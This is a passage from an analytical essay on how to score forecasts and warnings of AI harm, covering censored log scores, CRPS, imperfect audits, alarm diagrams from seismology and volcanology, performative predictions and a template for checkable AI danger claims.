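The two proper rules differ most on rare events. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is barely worse. Their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who gave the catastrophe no chance gets a log score of minus infinity.

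### Scoring a wait that is not over

A forecast of when harm will come must spread probability over many dates. If harm comes at time t, the log score is the logarithm of the forecast's density at t, which is the probability per year assigned to that moment. If scoring stops at time t and harm has not come, the score is the logarithm of S(t), the forecast probability of no harm by t. Statisticians call the second case a *censored observation*, because the scorer knows only that harm had not come by t. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

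Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this version of the log score is proper if, among cases with the same known features, the time when scoring stops is independent of the time when the event would occur. A closing date fixed in advance meets this condition. A medical trial may not meet it if patients drop out because they are about to die. Their records end before their deaths, so a forecaster who predicted long lives scores better than she should.

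If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Scores could be recorded only if people survived, so a forecaster could get a perfect score of zero by calling extinction impossible. Scoring can therefore encourage honest forecasts only about harms that leave people alive to record the scores.

Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, found that the proof also relies on implicit assumptions, which matter when forecasters divide time into blocks. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to harm in 2028 and 60% to harm later or never, and scoring stops in June 2028 with no harm so far. The scorer does not know how much of the 10% belonged to the second half of the year. Yanagisawa's version of the log score divides the credit between the two blocks, but it is proper only if the scorer knows the right proportions, which depend on the true distribution.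 Organisers can avoid this problem by ending the scoring period at the end of a year.

### Hazards of 5% and 20%

Suppose one forecaster expects a constant hazard of 5% a year and another expects 20%, and scoring stops after five years. If no harm comes in that time, the first scores −0.25 and the second −1.0. If harm comes at the end of year four, the first scores log(0.05) − 0.2, or about −3.2, and the second scores log(0.2) − 0.8, or about −2.4.

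| Result | Forecaster who says 5% | Forecaster who says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Five quiet years | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| Harm at the end of year four | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| Average score if the hazard is really 5% | −0.88 | −1.24 |
| Average score if the hazard is really 20% | −2.05 | −1.65 |

Only the gap between the two forecasters' scores matters. Measuring time in months would lower both scores for harm by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. The last two rows show that the rule is proper, since the forecaster with the right hazard scores better on average.

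The less accurate forecaster may score better on any single occasion. If the hazard is really 20%, there is still a 37% chance of five quiet years, which would leave the forecaster who said 5% ahead. The lower forecast leads for as long as nothing happens, so a yearly ranking of people who forecast an AI catastrophe would put the least worried at the top every year until one came. Quiet years are evidence for a lower hazard, though weak evidence, so the lower forecast's lead is not a fault in the scoring rule.

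### Near misses and misleading scores

The log score gives no credit for being close, so someone who was certain of harm in 2030 gets the same score whether it comes in 2031 or 2080. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) gives a better score to forecasts that are closer to the actual date. For each date, the scorer squares the difference between the forecast probability that the event has happened by then and the outcome, which is 1 if it has happened and 0 if it has not. The CRPS is the sum of these squares over all dates, so it adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline.

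The CRPS is in years, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single date, it equals the size of the miss, as Gneiting notes in lecture slides. If someone says 2030 and the event comes in 2033, the score is 3 years. Someone who gave even chances to 2030 and 2034 would score 1 year. Scoring a forecaster who thinks the event may never happen requires a closing date, because otherwise the squared gaps would keep adding up forever after the event happened.

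A widely used adaptation of this score, the survival-CRPS, can favor dishonest forecasts when there is a fixed closing date. It adds up the gaps after that date for cases in which the event occurred, but not for other cases. Rindt and colleagues show that a forecaster therefore gets the best average score by claiming that the event is certain to happen by the closing date. If the hazard in the example above really is 5%, the honest forecast has an average penalty of 1.83 years. The forecaster can reduce this to 0.49 years by reporting the same probabilities until the final day of the five years and putting all the remaining probability on that day. This raises her stated chance of harm within five years from the 22% she believes to 100%.

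In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers and Van Wallendael (2026) remedy this by converting the forecast into a forecast of what the scorer will be able to see before scoring it. With a fixed closing date, the scorer compares forecast and outcome up to that date and ignores everything after it. The honest forecaster's average penalty is then 0.49 years, and putting extra probability on the last day no longer helps. Jonkers and Van Wallendael prove that their method is proper under the same kind of independence condition as the log score.

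Other popular scores can also favour a false forecast. *Concordance* measures only whether a forecaster ranks cases in the right order of risk. Rindt and colleagues built an example in which a false forecast had a concordance of 0.75 and the true one only 0.54, while the log score strongly favoured the true one. Another method gives extra weight to some of the observed cases to make up for the censored ones, then applies the Brier score. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes this weighting as standard. Rindt and colleagues show that it can favour a false forecast if the risk of dropping out differs between cases and the weights ignore the difference. Organisers of a contest on AI dates should use the log score or the corrected CRPS, and publish the closing date before the forecasts come in.

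### Dated forecasts about AI

Real forecasts rarely come in a form these rules can use directly. Metaculus forecasters come closest, because they give whole distributions. Yudkowsky and Soares, using one figure a year, showed the Metaculus estimate for general AI moving from 2049 in 2021 to 2033 in 2023. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* recorded a larger swing, from mid-2057 to October 2031 within one year. The estimate has since been steadier. A 2026 snapshot has a median of November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

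Each version of a forecast can be scored separately, though changing a forecast is not a failure. Suppose the 2021 and 2023 medians came from constant hazards of about 2.5% and 6.9% a year. Over three years from 2023 without general AI, the older forecast scores −0.07 and the newer one −0.21, so the estimate the community abandoned is still ahead. If general AI arrived seven years after the 2023 forecast, the older forecast would score −3.9 and the newer one would score better, at −3.2.

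The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its dates more publicly than most. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think that the event will probably come after 2029. Reaching 2028 without the event would not refute this forecast, because the forecaster never claimed that it would happen by then.

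In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

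Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that this means a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the log score for that forecast is below −3.2, while a forecast of 25% would have scored −1.4. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so the speed-up due to AI may not have reached 1.7-fold. The miss is still a good reason to doubt the August model, and some reason to be cautious about the new forecast, which Lifland and colleagues made quickly after finding the old one wrong.

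The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). A year given without probabilities has no log score, but people can measure how many years off it was.

Ege Erdil, one of the three who called the doom stories unfalsifiable and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If there is no such explosion by the end of 2028, Erdil's Brier score will be 0.04 and Kokotajlo's at least 0.25. If there is one, Erdil's will be 0.64 and Kokotajlo's at most 0.25. Neither result would be strong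 evidence for either view. If Kokotajlo's figure were exactly 50%, the absence of an explosion would multiply the odds favoring Erdil's view over Kokotajlo's by only 1.6.

| Forecast | When people can score it |
|---|---|
| Erdil: by the end of 2027, AI can beat any game on Steam, and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed | End of 2027, as right or wrong |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | End of 2027 |
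| Erdil (20%) and Kokotajlo (over 50%): AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | End of 2028 |
| Sentinel: superhuman AI in about 2028 | On arrival, by the size of the miss |
| Metaculus: general AI, median November 2030 | A censored score in 2028, a final one on arrival |
| Erdil: full automation, median 2040 | A censored score in 2028 if Erdil supplies the whole distribution |

The second row needs an agreed judge, because people could argue for years over "virtually all tasks". The forecast for AI researchers is even harder to settle, because it depends on whether a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up its AI, and no company has to make that choice. Lifland and colleagues also assume there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments slowed development because such an AI seemed close, scoring would stop just when the forecast was about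 to come true, which would break the independence condition.

Forecasters can learn more from many small predictions than from one large one. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. That record supports taking earlier dates seriously, though it covers one period of unusually fast progress.

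### Dates for harm

All the forecasts in the table are about when AI will be able to do certain things. The Metaculus question on general AI, for instance, requires a system that can pass a demanding Turing test and assemble a car from instructions, whether or not it hurts anyone. In the 2026 snapshot, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after such a system arrived. Kokotajlo comes closer to saying when harm will come. He told Patel that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. But someone who accepts Kokotajlo's dates for AI's abilities and the Metaculus forecasters' view of the danger would expect very capable AI soon and consider extinction very unlikely.

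A few forecasts give dates for harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced predictions by four AI models. Their median probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity is 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. A panel of human experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These forecasts can be scored, but if no catastrophe occurs by the end of 2030, the log scores will be −0.005 for the models and −0.003 for the panel, which is almost no difference. The institute's models also forecast smaller harms, such as AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Forecasts of even smaller harms would build a useful record faster.

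### Turning "soon" into a forecast

None of these rules can score an undated warning. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that smarter-than-human AI might take another ten years or might follow from a breakthrough tomorrow. They give neither a probability density for the arrival date nor a probability that it won't arrive within the next five years. A scorer would have to make up these numbers and would then be grading their own guesses.

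A person who is very unsure of the date can still give a probability distribution for it. Warning that harm could come "at any time" suggests a constant hazard, since it implies that no year is riskier than another, and the person then has to supply only one number. If they choose an even chance of harm within ten years, the hazard is 6.9% a year, and each year without harm lowers their log score by 0.069.

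"Soon" needs two numbers if harm may never come. Suppose a warner gives a 60% chance that harm will ever come, and says that if it does, there is an even chance of its coming within five years. With a constant hazard for the harmful case, the probability of no harm by year t is

S(t) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5^(t/5).

The warner's score is −0.36 after five years without harm and −0.60 after ten. As long as harm doesn't come, it can't fall below −0.92, the logarithm of the 40% chance that harm never comes. If harm comes at the end of year four, the score is −3.0, slightly better than that of the forecaster who said 5% a year.

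People who dislike formulas can give the chance of harm within one year, five years and twenty years, and leave the rest for "later or never". The log score works on those blocks as long as scoring stops at the end of one. A wide distribution is the ordinary way to express ignorance about timing, which answers an objection Yudkowsky and Soares could make, that any such figures would claim knowledge they do not have. Spreading the probability widely rules out both outstanding and disastrous scores.

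If a warner gives only a minimum, such as a hazard of at least 5% a year, we can calculate only the best score the warning could have. After five years without harm, that is −0.25, but the actual score could be much worse if the warner had 20% in mind. Such a warner is mainly making a claim about the present, which should be scored in a way that does not depend on the date of harm.

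## Scoring claims that a dangerous state exists

A warner can be right that a system is dangerous and wrong about how long harm will take to arrive. The log score can grade the two judgements separately if an inspection later reveals what state the system was in. The forecaster gives a probability that the dangerous state exists, and then probabilities for the waiting time in each case. The probability she gave to what happened is the product of the two, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

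log score = log(probability of the state) + log(probability of the timing, given that state).

Suppose Maria gives a 70% chance that a system is dangerous and, if it is, a 20% chance of it causing harm each year. Tom puts these chances at 30% and 5%. Five years pass without harm, and an inspection then shows that the system was dangerous all along.

| | Score for the state | Score for the timing | Total |
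|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | −0.36 | −1.00 | −1.36 |
| Tom | −1.20 | −0.25 | −1.45 |

The totals are almost equal, but Maria was much better at recognising the danger and Tom was much better at judging when harm would come. Someone deciding whose safety inspections to trust should look at the first column.

### When nobody inspects the system

Without an inspection, the only evidence is whether harm has occurred, and that cannot separate the two judgements. For example, one forecaster might give a 50% chance that the hazard is 10% a year and a 50% chance that there is no hazard. Another might be certain that the hazard is 5% a year. Both would give about a 95% chance of a first year without harm.

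Their forecasts diverge later. After ten years the chance of no harm is 68% for the first forecaster and 61% for the second, so a long record covering many similar systems could show which is closer. But a third forecaster might be certain that every system is dangerous, with a hazard that starts at 5% a year and falls smoothly to 2.7% after ten years. That forecast gives the same chance of no harm as the first one at every date. No record of when harm first came, however long, could show whether half the systems were dangerous or all of them started out dangerous and gradually became safer. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*.

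Repeated small harms would help test the claim, because they would cluster in the same systems if only some systems were dangerous. But harms may also cluster because one successful attack on a system teaches other attackers how to repeat it. The most direct test is to examine the system itself, as an engineer examines a bridge.

### Scoring against an imperfect audit

An audit of an AI system will sometimes be wrong. Suppose outside testers detect 80% of dangerous systems (the audit's *sensitivity*) and clear 90% of safe ones (its *specificity*). A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of danger should then expect a 59% chance that the audit reports danger. If the scorer treats the audit as the truth, forecasting 59% rather than 70% gives her the best expected Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 2% would do best by forecasting 11%.

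Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct for this when the error rates are known. Let m be the chance that the audit misses a dangerous system, and f the chance that it flags a safe one. Let D be the score the forecast would get if the system were truly dangerous, and S its score if the system were truly safe. The corrected scores are

audit reports danger: [(1 − f)·D − m·S] ÷ (1 − m − f)

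audit reports safety: [(1 − m)·S − f·D] ÷ (1 − m − f).

For the 70% forecast, D is 0.09 and S is 0.49. With m at 0.2 and f at 0.1, the corrected Brier score is about −0.02 if the audit reports danger and 0.55 if it reports safety. Zero is normally a perfect score, but the corrected score can fall below it to make up for the times the audit misses a danger. If the system is dangerous, the forecaster gets −0.02 four times in five and 0.55 once in five, which averages 0.09. If it is safe, her average is 0.49. A perfect audit would give her the same scores, so she again does best on average by reporting her true probability.

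The correction makes individual scores noisier, so a scorer needs more audited systems. Comparing the 70% forecaster with one who always says 50% would take about 2.4 times as many systems as with a perfect audit. If the audit had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55%, barely better than tossing a coin, it would take about 52 times as many.

A more serious difficulty is that the scorer has to know the audit's error rates. If the audit above detects only 60% of dangerous systems but the scorer assumes 80%, a forecaster who believes 70% will get the best expected score by reporting 50%. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied this kind of scoring to forecasts about scientific claims that nobody would ever check, and names finding a proxy with known error rates as the remaining challenge. AI auditors could measure their error rates in blind trials on models of known ability.

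Liu and Chen also offer a way to estimate the error rates from the forecasters' own reports, by counting how often two or three of them agree. The method requires many forecasters, many questions, and errors that are independent given the true answer. People who forecast AI risk tend to read the same papers and each other's blogs, so their errors are probably not independent, and the method could score a shared error as accuracy.

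An *uplift trial*, which compares people working with and without a model's help, can also serve as the proxy. A small trial might detect only 40% of harmful effects and report an effect in 2.5% of cases where there is none. Under the correction, a positive result from that trial would shift the comparison between a forecaster who said 70% and one who said 30% by 3.7 times as much as a negative result would. This is reasonable because a weak trial often misses real effects.

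*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) points out that penalties which work when checks are perfect can punish honest people when checks are noisy. If a regulator simply fined developers whose safety claims failed an audit, and the audit had a specificity of 90%, one in ten developers who truthfully reported a safe system would pay the fine.

### Proxies that are numbers

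Many proxies for danger are numbers, such as a benchmark score. Finance also relies on proxies for volatility, which nobody can observe directly, even afterwards. Analysts often use the square of the day's return, which is right on average but very noisy. In *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, Patton (2011) worked out which scoring rules still rank forecasts correctly with such a proxy.

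Patton found that only two of nine commonly used rules still make the true variance the best forecast when forecasts are scored against a proxy. They are the squared error and a rule called QLIKE, which depends on the ratio of the proxy to the forecast. Researchers had adopted several of the others because they seemed less sensitive to extreme days. If returns follow a normal distribution, a rule that takes square roots before comparing favors variance forecasts that are 36% too low, and one based on squared percentage errors favors forecasts that are three times the true variance. A better proxy reduces these biases. With returns measured every five minutes, the square-root rule's bias falls below 1% in Patton's simplest model.

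The two sound rules can rank the same forecasts differently. Patton compared two imperfect forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares. One scored clearly better under QLIKE, while the other scored better under squared error, though not significantly. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat, 2020) also shows that two rules that pass Patton's test can produce quite different rankings. A contest organiser therefore has to choose the rule in advance.

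Patton's guarantee also requires the proxy to be right on average. Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, object that the proxy most analysts use is probably biased. AI benchmarks can be biased too. If testers give a model too little time or computing power, its scores will understate what it can do, and a forecaster will score best by predicting the test result instead of the model's ability.

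### How much of the time is the alarm on?

People who issue warnings often declare an alarm instead of giving a probability. Earthquake researchers grade alarms with the *Molchan diagram*, which plots the share of events missed against the share of time spent on alert. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, describe a simple summary of the diagram, the efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − share of events missed − share of time on alert.

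An alarm that is on 20% of the time and catches 60% of earthquakes has an efficiency of 0.4. An alarm switched on at random for 20% of the time will catch about 20% of earthquakes, so its efficiency is about zero. A permanent alarm catches every earthquake but is on 100% of the time, so its efficiency is also zero, the same as never giving a warning.

A run of successes can be luck. Zechar and Jordan (2008) note in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* that the binomial distribution is enough to test a single alarm. If an alarm is on 20% of the time and four out of five earthquakes occur while it is on, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is 0.7%. A permanent alarm is certain to be on for all five, so its success is not evidence of skill.

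Some places also have more earthquakes than others, so an alarm covering only the most active faults would look skilful even if it added nothing to what everyone knew. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a version of the diagram that weights each place by its past rate of earthquakes. Scoring AI alarms would require a similar weighting. An alert covering the three largest developers would catch most incidents simply because they have most of the users.

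Molchan and Keilis-Borok also work out when an alarm should be on to minimise total losses. It should be on whenever the hazard rate exceeds the yearly cost of the alarm divided by the extra loss if the event happens without one. If an alarm costs $10 million a year and an unexpected event costs an extra $200 million, the threshold is 5% a year. Someone issuing a warning can therefore calculate the minimum hazard it should state from the cost of the recommended precautions and the extra loss without them.

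Efficiency is a poor target because maximising it means raising an alarm whenever the hazard is even slightly above average. The alarm may then switch on and off constantly. Molchan and Keilis-Borok mention adding a penalty for each switch, partly to avoid crying wolf.

The diagram requires events to count, and there have been no AI catastrophes, so the share that an alarm missed is zero divided by zero. Researchers could already use the method to grade alarms about smaller harms, such as cyberattacks that cost more than a stated amount.

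### The record of volcanic alert levels

Earthquake and weather services usually call an alarm false if no event follows, even if the danger was real. Volcanologists have tried to avoid this, because magma can rise and then stop underground, so a volcano can be dangerous without erupting.

Many observatories publish an alert level, a number or colour that shows how restless a volcano is. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared these levels with 194 eruptions of 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013.

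| What the observatory did | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised the level | 75 | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not high enough | 28 | 14% |
| Raised it step by step to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Winson and colleagues count the last two rows, about 19% of eruptions, as appropriate. They also found that the observatory later lowered a third of all alerts without an eruption, which implies about 59 such alerts. After reading reports on these episodes, they concluded that the alerts had matched the state of the volcano. Counting them as correct raises the share of appropriate alerts to 55%.

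Observatories raised about 102 alerts before any eruption had begun. If every alert without an eruption counts as a false alarm, the false-alarm rate among them is 58% or more. Winson and colleagues judged those 59 alerts correct, which is closer to what an alert level is meant to describe. But their judgement is generous, because they relied partly on the observatories' own reports, and an observatory that has just raised an alert has an incentive to report unrest.

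Winson and colleagues cannot say what share of dangerous states the observatories missed, because their data omit episodes in which a volcano became restless, nobody raised the alert level and it did not erupt. Any record of AI incidents would have the same gap, because it would omit a dangerous model that nobody flagged or misused.

Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise alerts more freely, since late and missing alerts outnumber premature ones by 151 to 5. But the 5 excludes the 59 alerts without an eruption, which can also do harm, for example by keeping a family off its farm for two months. Better instruments may be a less disruptive way to improve alerts. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, 14% of eruptions had appropriate alerts, compared with 43% at volcanoes with three or four and better supporting equipment, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

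Winson and colleagues looked for a rise in the alert level before each eruption. If an observatory had kept its alert permanently at the highest level, they would therefore have classed all its eruptions as missed.

### Warnings with several levels

AI developers, like volcanologists, use graded levels of danger. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) describes a score for such warnings, designed at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The organisation issuing the warnings chooses a number α between 0 and 1. At each threshold between levels, the penalty is α for a missed warning and 1 − α for an unneeded one. The organisation can give some thresholds more weight than others. A forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the highest level for which the chance of conditions at least that severe exceeds 1 − α.

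Taggart and colleagues tried this on two years of daily rainfall forecasts, with thresholds at 50 mm and 100 mm. They set α at 0.75, so forecasters should warn when the chance exceeds 25%, and made errors at the 100 mm threshold count four times as much. The table applies their penalties to their counts for 78,713 forecasts and adds two forecasters who ignore the weather.

| Forecaster | Penalty for missed warnings | Penalty for unneeded warnings | Total |
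|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 483 | 72 | 555 |
| Official forecast, edited by meteorologists | 280 | 287 | 567 |
| Never warns | 735 | 0 | 735 |
| Always warns of very heavy rain | 0 | 98,146 | 98,146 |

The scores of the two real systems are too close to separate statistically, but the automated system warned too rarely and the meteorologists warned too often. Always warning scores very badly, because very heavy rain fell in only 114 of the cases. Never warning scores not much worse than the real systems, which shows how little credit a forecaster can earn when the event is rare. If the event happened in more than 25% of cases, the score would correctly rank always warning above never warning.

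Forecasters can score well on more familiar measures by warning badly. Taggart and colleagues point out that a forecaster can get a perfect detection rate by always warning and can avoid false alarms by never warning. The Bureau's fire-weather service aims to detect at least 70% of events and to keep unneeded warnings to at most 40% of all warnings. A forecaster who had detected plenty of events by late in the year but had issued too many unneeded warnings could best meet both targets by warning only when a fire-weather event was nearly certain.

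The score gives a clear meaning to a developer's statement that it cannot rule danger out. A developer that applies safeguards unless it is at least 95% sure that a model is below a threshold is acting as if α were 0.95, which treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as unneeded safeguards. If the developer published α, outsiders could ask whether 19 is the right number for a biological weapon and check whether the developer used the same number when a threshold would have delayed a profitable release.

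### How soon the alarm comes

An alarm about a state can also be correct but late. Engineers who monitor machinery compare the average delay between the start of a fault and the alarm with the average time between false alarms. Suppose a monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no fault and a 50% chance of detecting a fault when there is one, independently each month. On average, false alarms then come every 20 months and detection takes two checks. If a stricter threshold cuts the chances to 1% and 25%, false alarms come every 100 months on average and detection takes four checks.

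Average delay and average time between false alarms suit claims that a dangerous state exists because both can be calculated without waiting for harm. Someone does have to establish later when the state began. An AI developer could do this by running a new test on saved versions of its older models. Gaps between tests add to the delay, so a developer that tests every three months will find a new ability a month and a half late on average, even with a perfect test. An alarm that is always on has no delay, but its time between false alarms is zero, which is the worst possible score.

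### Warnings that prevent the harm

If people act on a warning and no harm follows, the warner may still have been right. She can allow for this with a conditional forecast, such as a 60% chance of harm within five years if nobody acts and 5% if people do. But if people act, only the 5% forecast can be scored. She could have said 90% instead of 60% to frighten them into acting, and her score would have been the same under any scoring rule.

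Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about what a precaution does. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is asked how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks, and how many if it does not. She may think that masks save lives and still give the higher number for the first question, because governments are most likely to require masks when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, a forecaster may expect more harm from AI if governments have paused its development, since they would probably pause only after something alarming had happened. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

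A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Scoring theory normally assumes that this doesn't happen, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, citing a 1956 statement of the assumption. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that do affect their outcomes, and calls a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after taking into account the effect of announcing it.

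In their example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces probability p, the real probability becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

The forecaster can honestly announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, because announcing any of these makes it the real probability. The honest 10% gives her an expected Brier score of 0.09. If she instead announces that a run is certain, its real probability becomes 94.6% and her expected score is 0.054, the best available. A proper scoring rule would therefore reward her for starting a bank run.

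When a warning prompts precautions, a forecaster can get a better expected Brier score by understating the danger. Suppose the chance of harm is 90% if nobody gives a warning, and falls by 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of probability the forecaster announces. The honest forecast is 69%, because announcing it makes the real chance 69%. But announcing 66% gives the best expected score, and leaves the real chance at 70%. The score improves because people take fewer precautions, which makes the harm more likely and so easier to predict.

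Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, a scorer can design rules that bring the forecaster's best announcement as close to honesty as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that no rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that removes the reward for manipulation in a similar model. Whether a dangerous state exists is a yes-or-no question, while a forecast of the year in which harm will come has many possible outcomes and so falls under the impossibility result.

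A warner can avoid most of the problem by making the state claim about a date that has already passed. An announcement in February cannot change what a model was able to do on January 1, although it could influence the auditors who later examine the model. The claim can also still be checked after precautions succeed, just as engineers can still measure how weak a bridge was after a city closes it.

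### Questions that nobody will ever settle

No audit can show what would have happened if governments had ignored a warning. For questions that nobody can settle, Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*. They divide skilled forecasters into groups and score each person by how closely they predict another group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to look for the truth can best predict its median by looking for the truth themselves. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range questions about such risks.

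In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would be resolved within weeks, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the real outcomes, another that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that its forecasts would not be scored. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored against the panel and −0.34 for the third group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

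The experiment shows that asking ordinary people to predict experts' forecasts can get them to work about as hard as asking them to predict the actual outcomes. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on those outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate. A panel forecasting extinction would not have that incentive.

Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is true. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all win by doing careful research and saying 500 million, or by doing none and saying zero. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person whom the others know to be diligent. Forecasters with private information also have a reason to leave it out of their forecast, because the other group will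 not have it. For this problem they propose large teams, which make it more likely that someone in the other group has found the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that none of them does is only 0.5%.

Neither remedy corrects an error that everyone shares. A forecaster who has good reasons to put the risk of extinction at 20% but expects the other group's median to be 1% will score best by saying 1%. In the 2022 extinction tournament, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', so a given answer's score would have depended mostly on which group the organisers chose as the target. Reciprocal scores can measure how well people understand each other's views and encourage them to do the research, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the agreed figure is right.

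### A template for an AI warning

Someone giving a warning could use a form like this one to let outsiders check a claim about the present. The model and all the figures are imaginary.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | On January 1, 2027, with its safeguards as they were that day, Model M enabled a person without specialist training to break into the network of a typical mid-sized company |
| Confidence | 70% |
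| Proxy | In March, outside testers give a saved copy of the model to untrained volunteers, who attack 40 replicas of company networks; the testers report danger if at least 10 attacks succeed |
| Error rates | The audit misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones, measured beforehand on models of known ability |
| Hazard floor | If the state exists and nobody withdraws the model or improves its safeguards, the hazard of an attack costing over $100 million is at least 10% a year, compared with a usual 2% |
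| Horizon | The whole of 2027 |
| Expiry | December 31, 2027, or the day the developer withdraws or replaces the model, if that is sooner |
| Withdrawal | Two audits with independent errors both report safety |

The entry for the state names a version of the model and a date, so the developer can't refute the claim by improving the model in February. The audit tests only what the model lets people do, so a critic could accept that the state exists and still reject the claim that the hazard is at least 10%. To support that claim, the warner would need other evidence, such as a record of how often attackers with similar tools have caused losses on that scale.

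The figures also determine when to withdraw the warning. A warner who uses α = 0.75 keeps the warning in force only while the chance of danger exceeds 25%. If one audit reports safety, the chance falls from 70% to 34%, and the warning stands. If a second audit also reports safety, the chance falls to 10%, and the warner should withdraw the warning. The second audit needs different tests and different testers, because a repeat of the first could make the same mistake.

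The expiry date keeps the warning from becoming a permanent alarm. In *Predictability of Volcano Eruption*, each alarm ends when an eruption occurs or a fixed period runs out. A warner who still believes the AI claim in 2028 can issue a new warning, with its own audit and score, and anyone can then add up how much of the time the warnings were in force.

The claim implies at least a 6.7% chance of a major attack during 2027 if nobody acts, so forecasters can score that part too. But a year without a major attack would be weak evidence that the warner was wrong. If the chance of an attack that year is 10% in the dangerous state and 2% otherwise, the absence of one lowers the probability that the state existed only from 70% to 68%. One audit that reports safety lowers it from 70% to 34%, and the testers can deliver the audit by the end of March.
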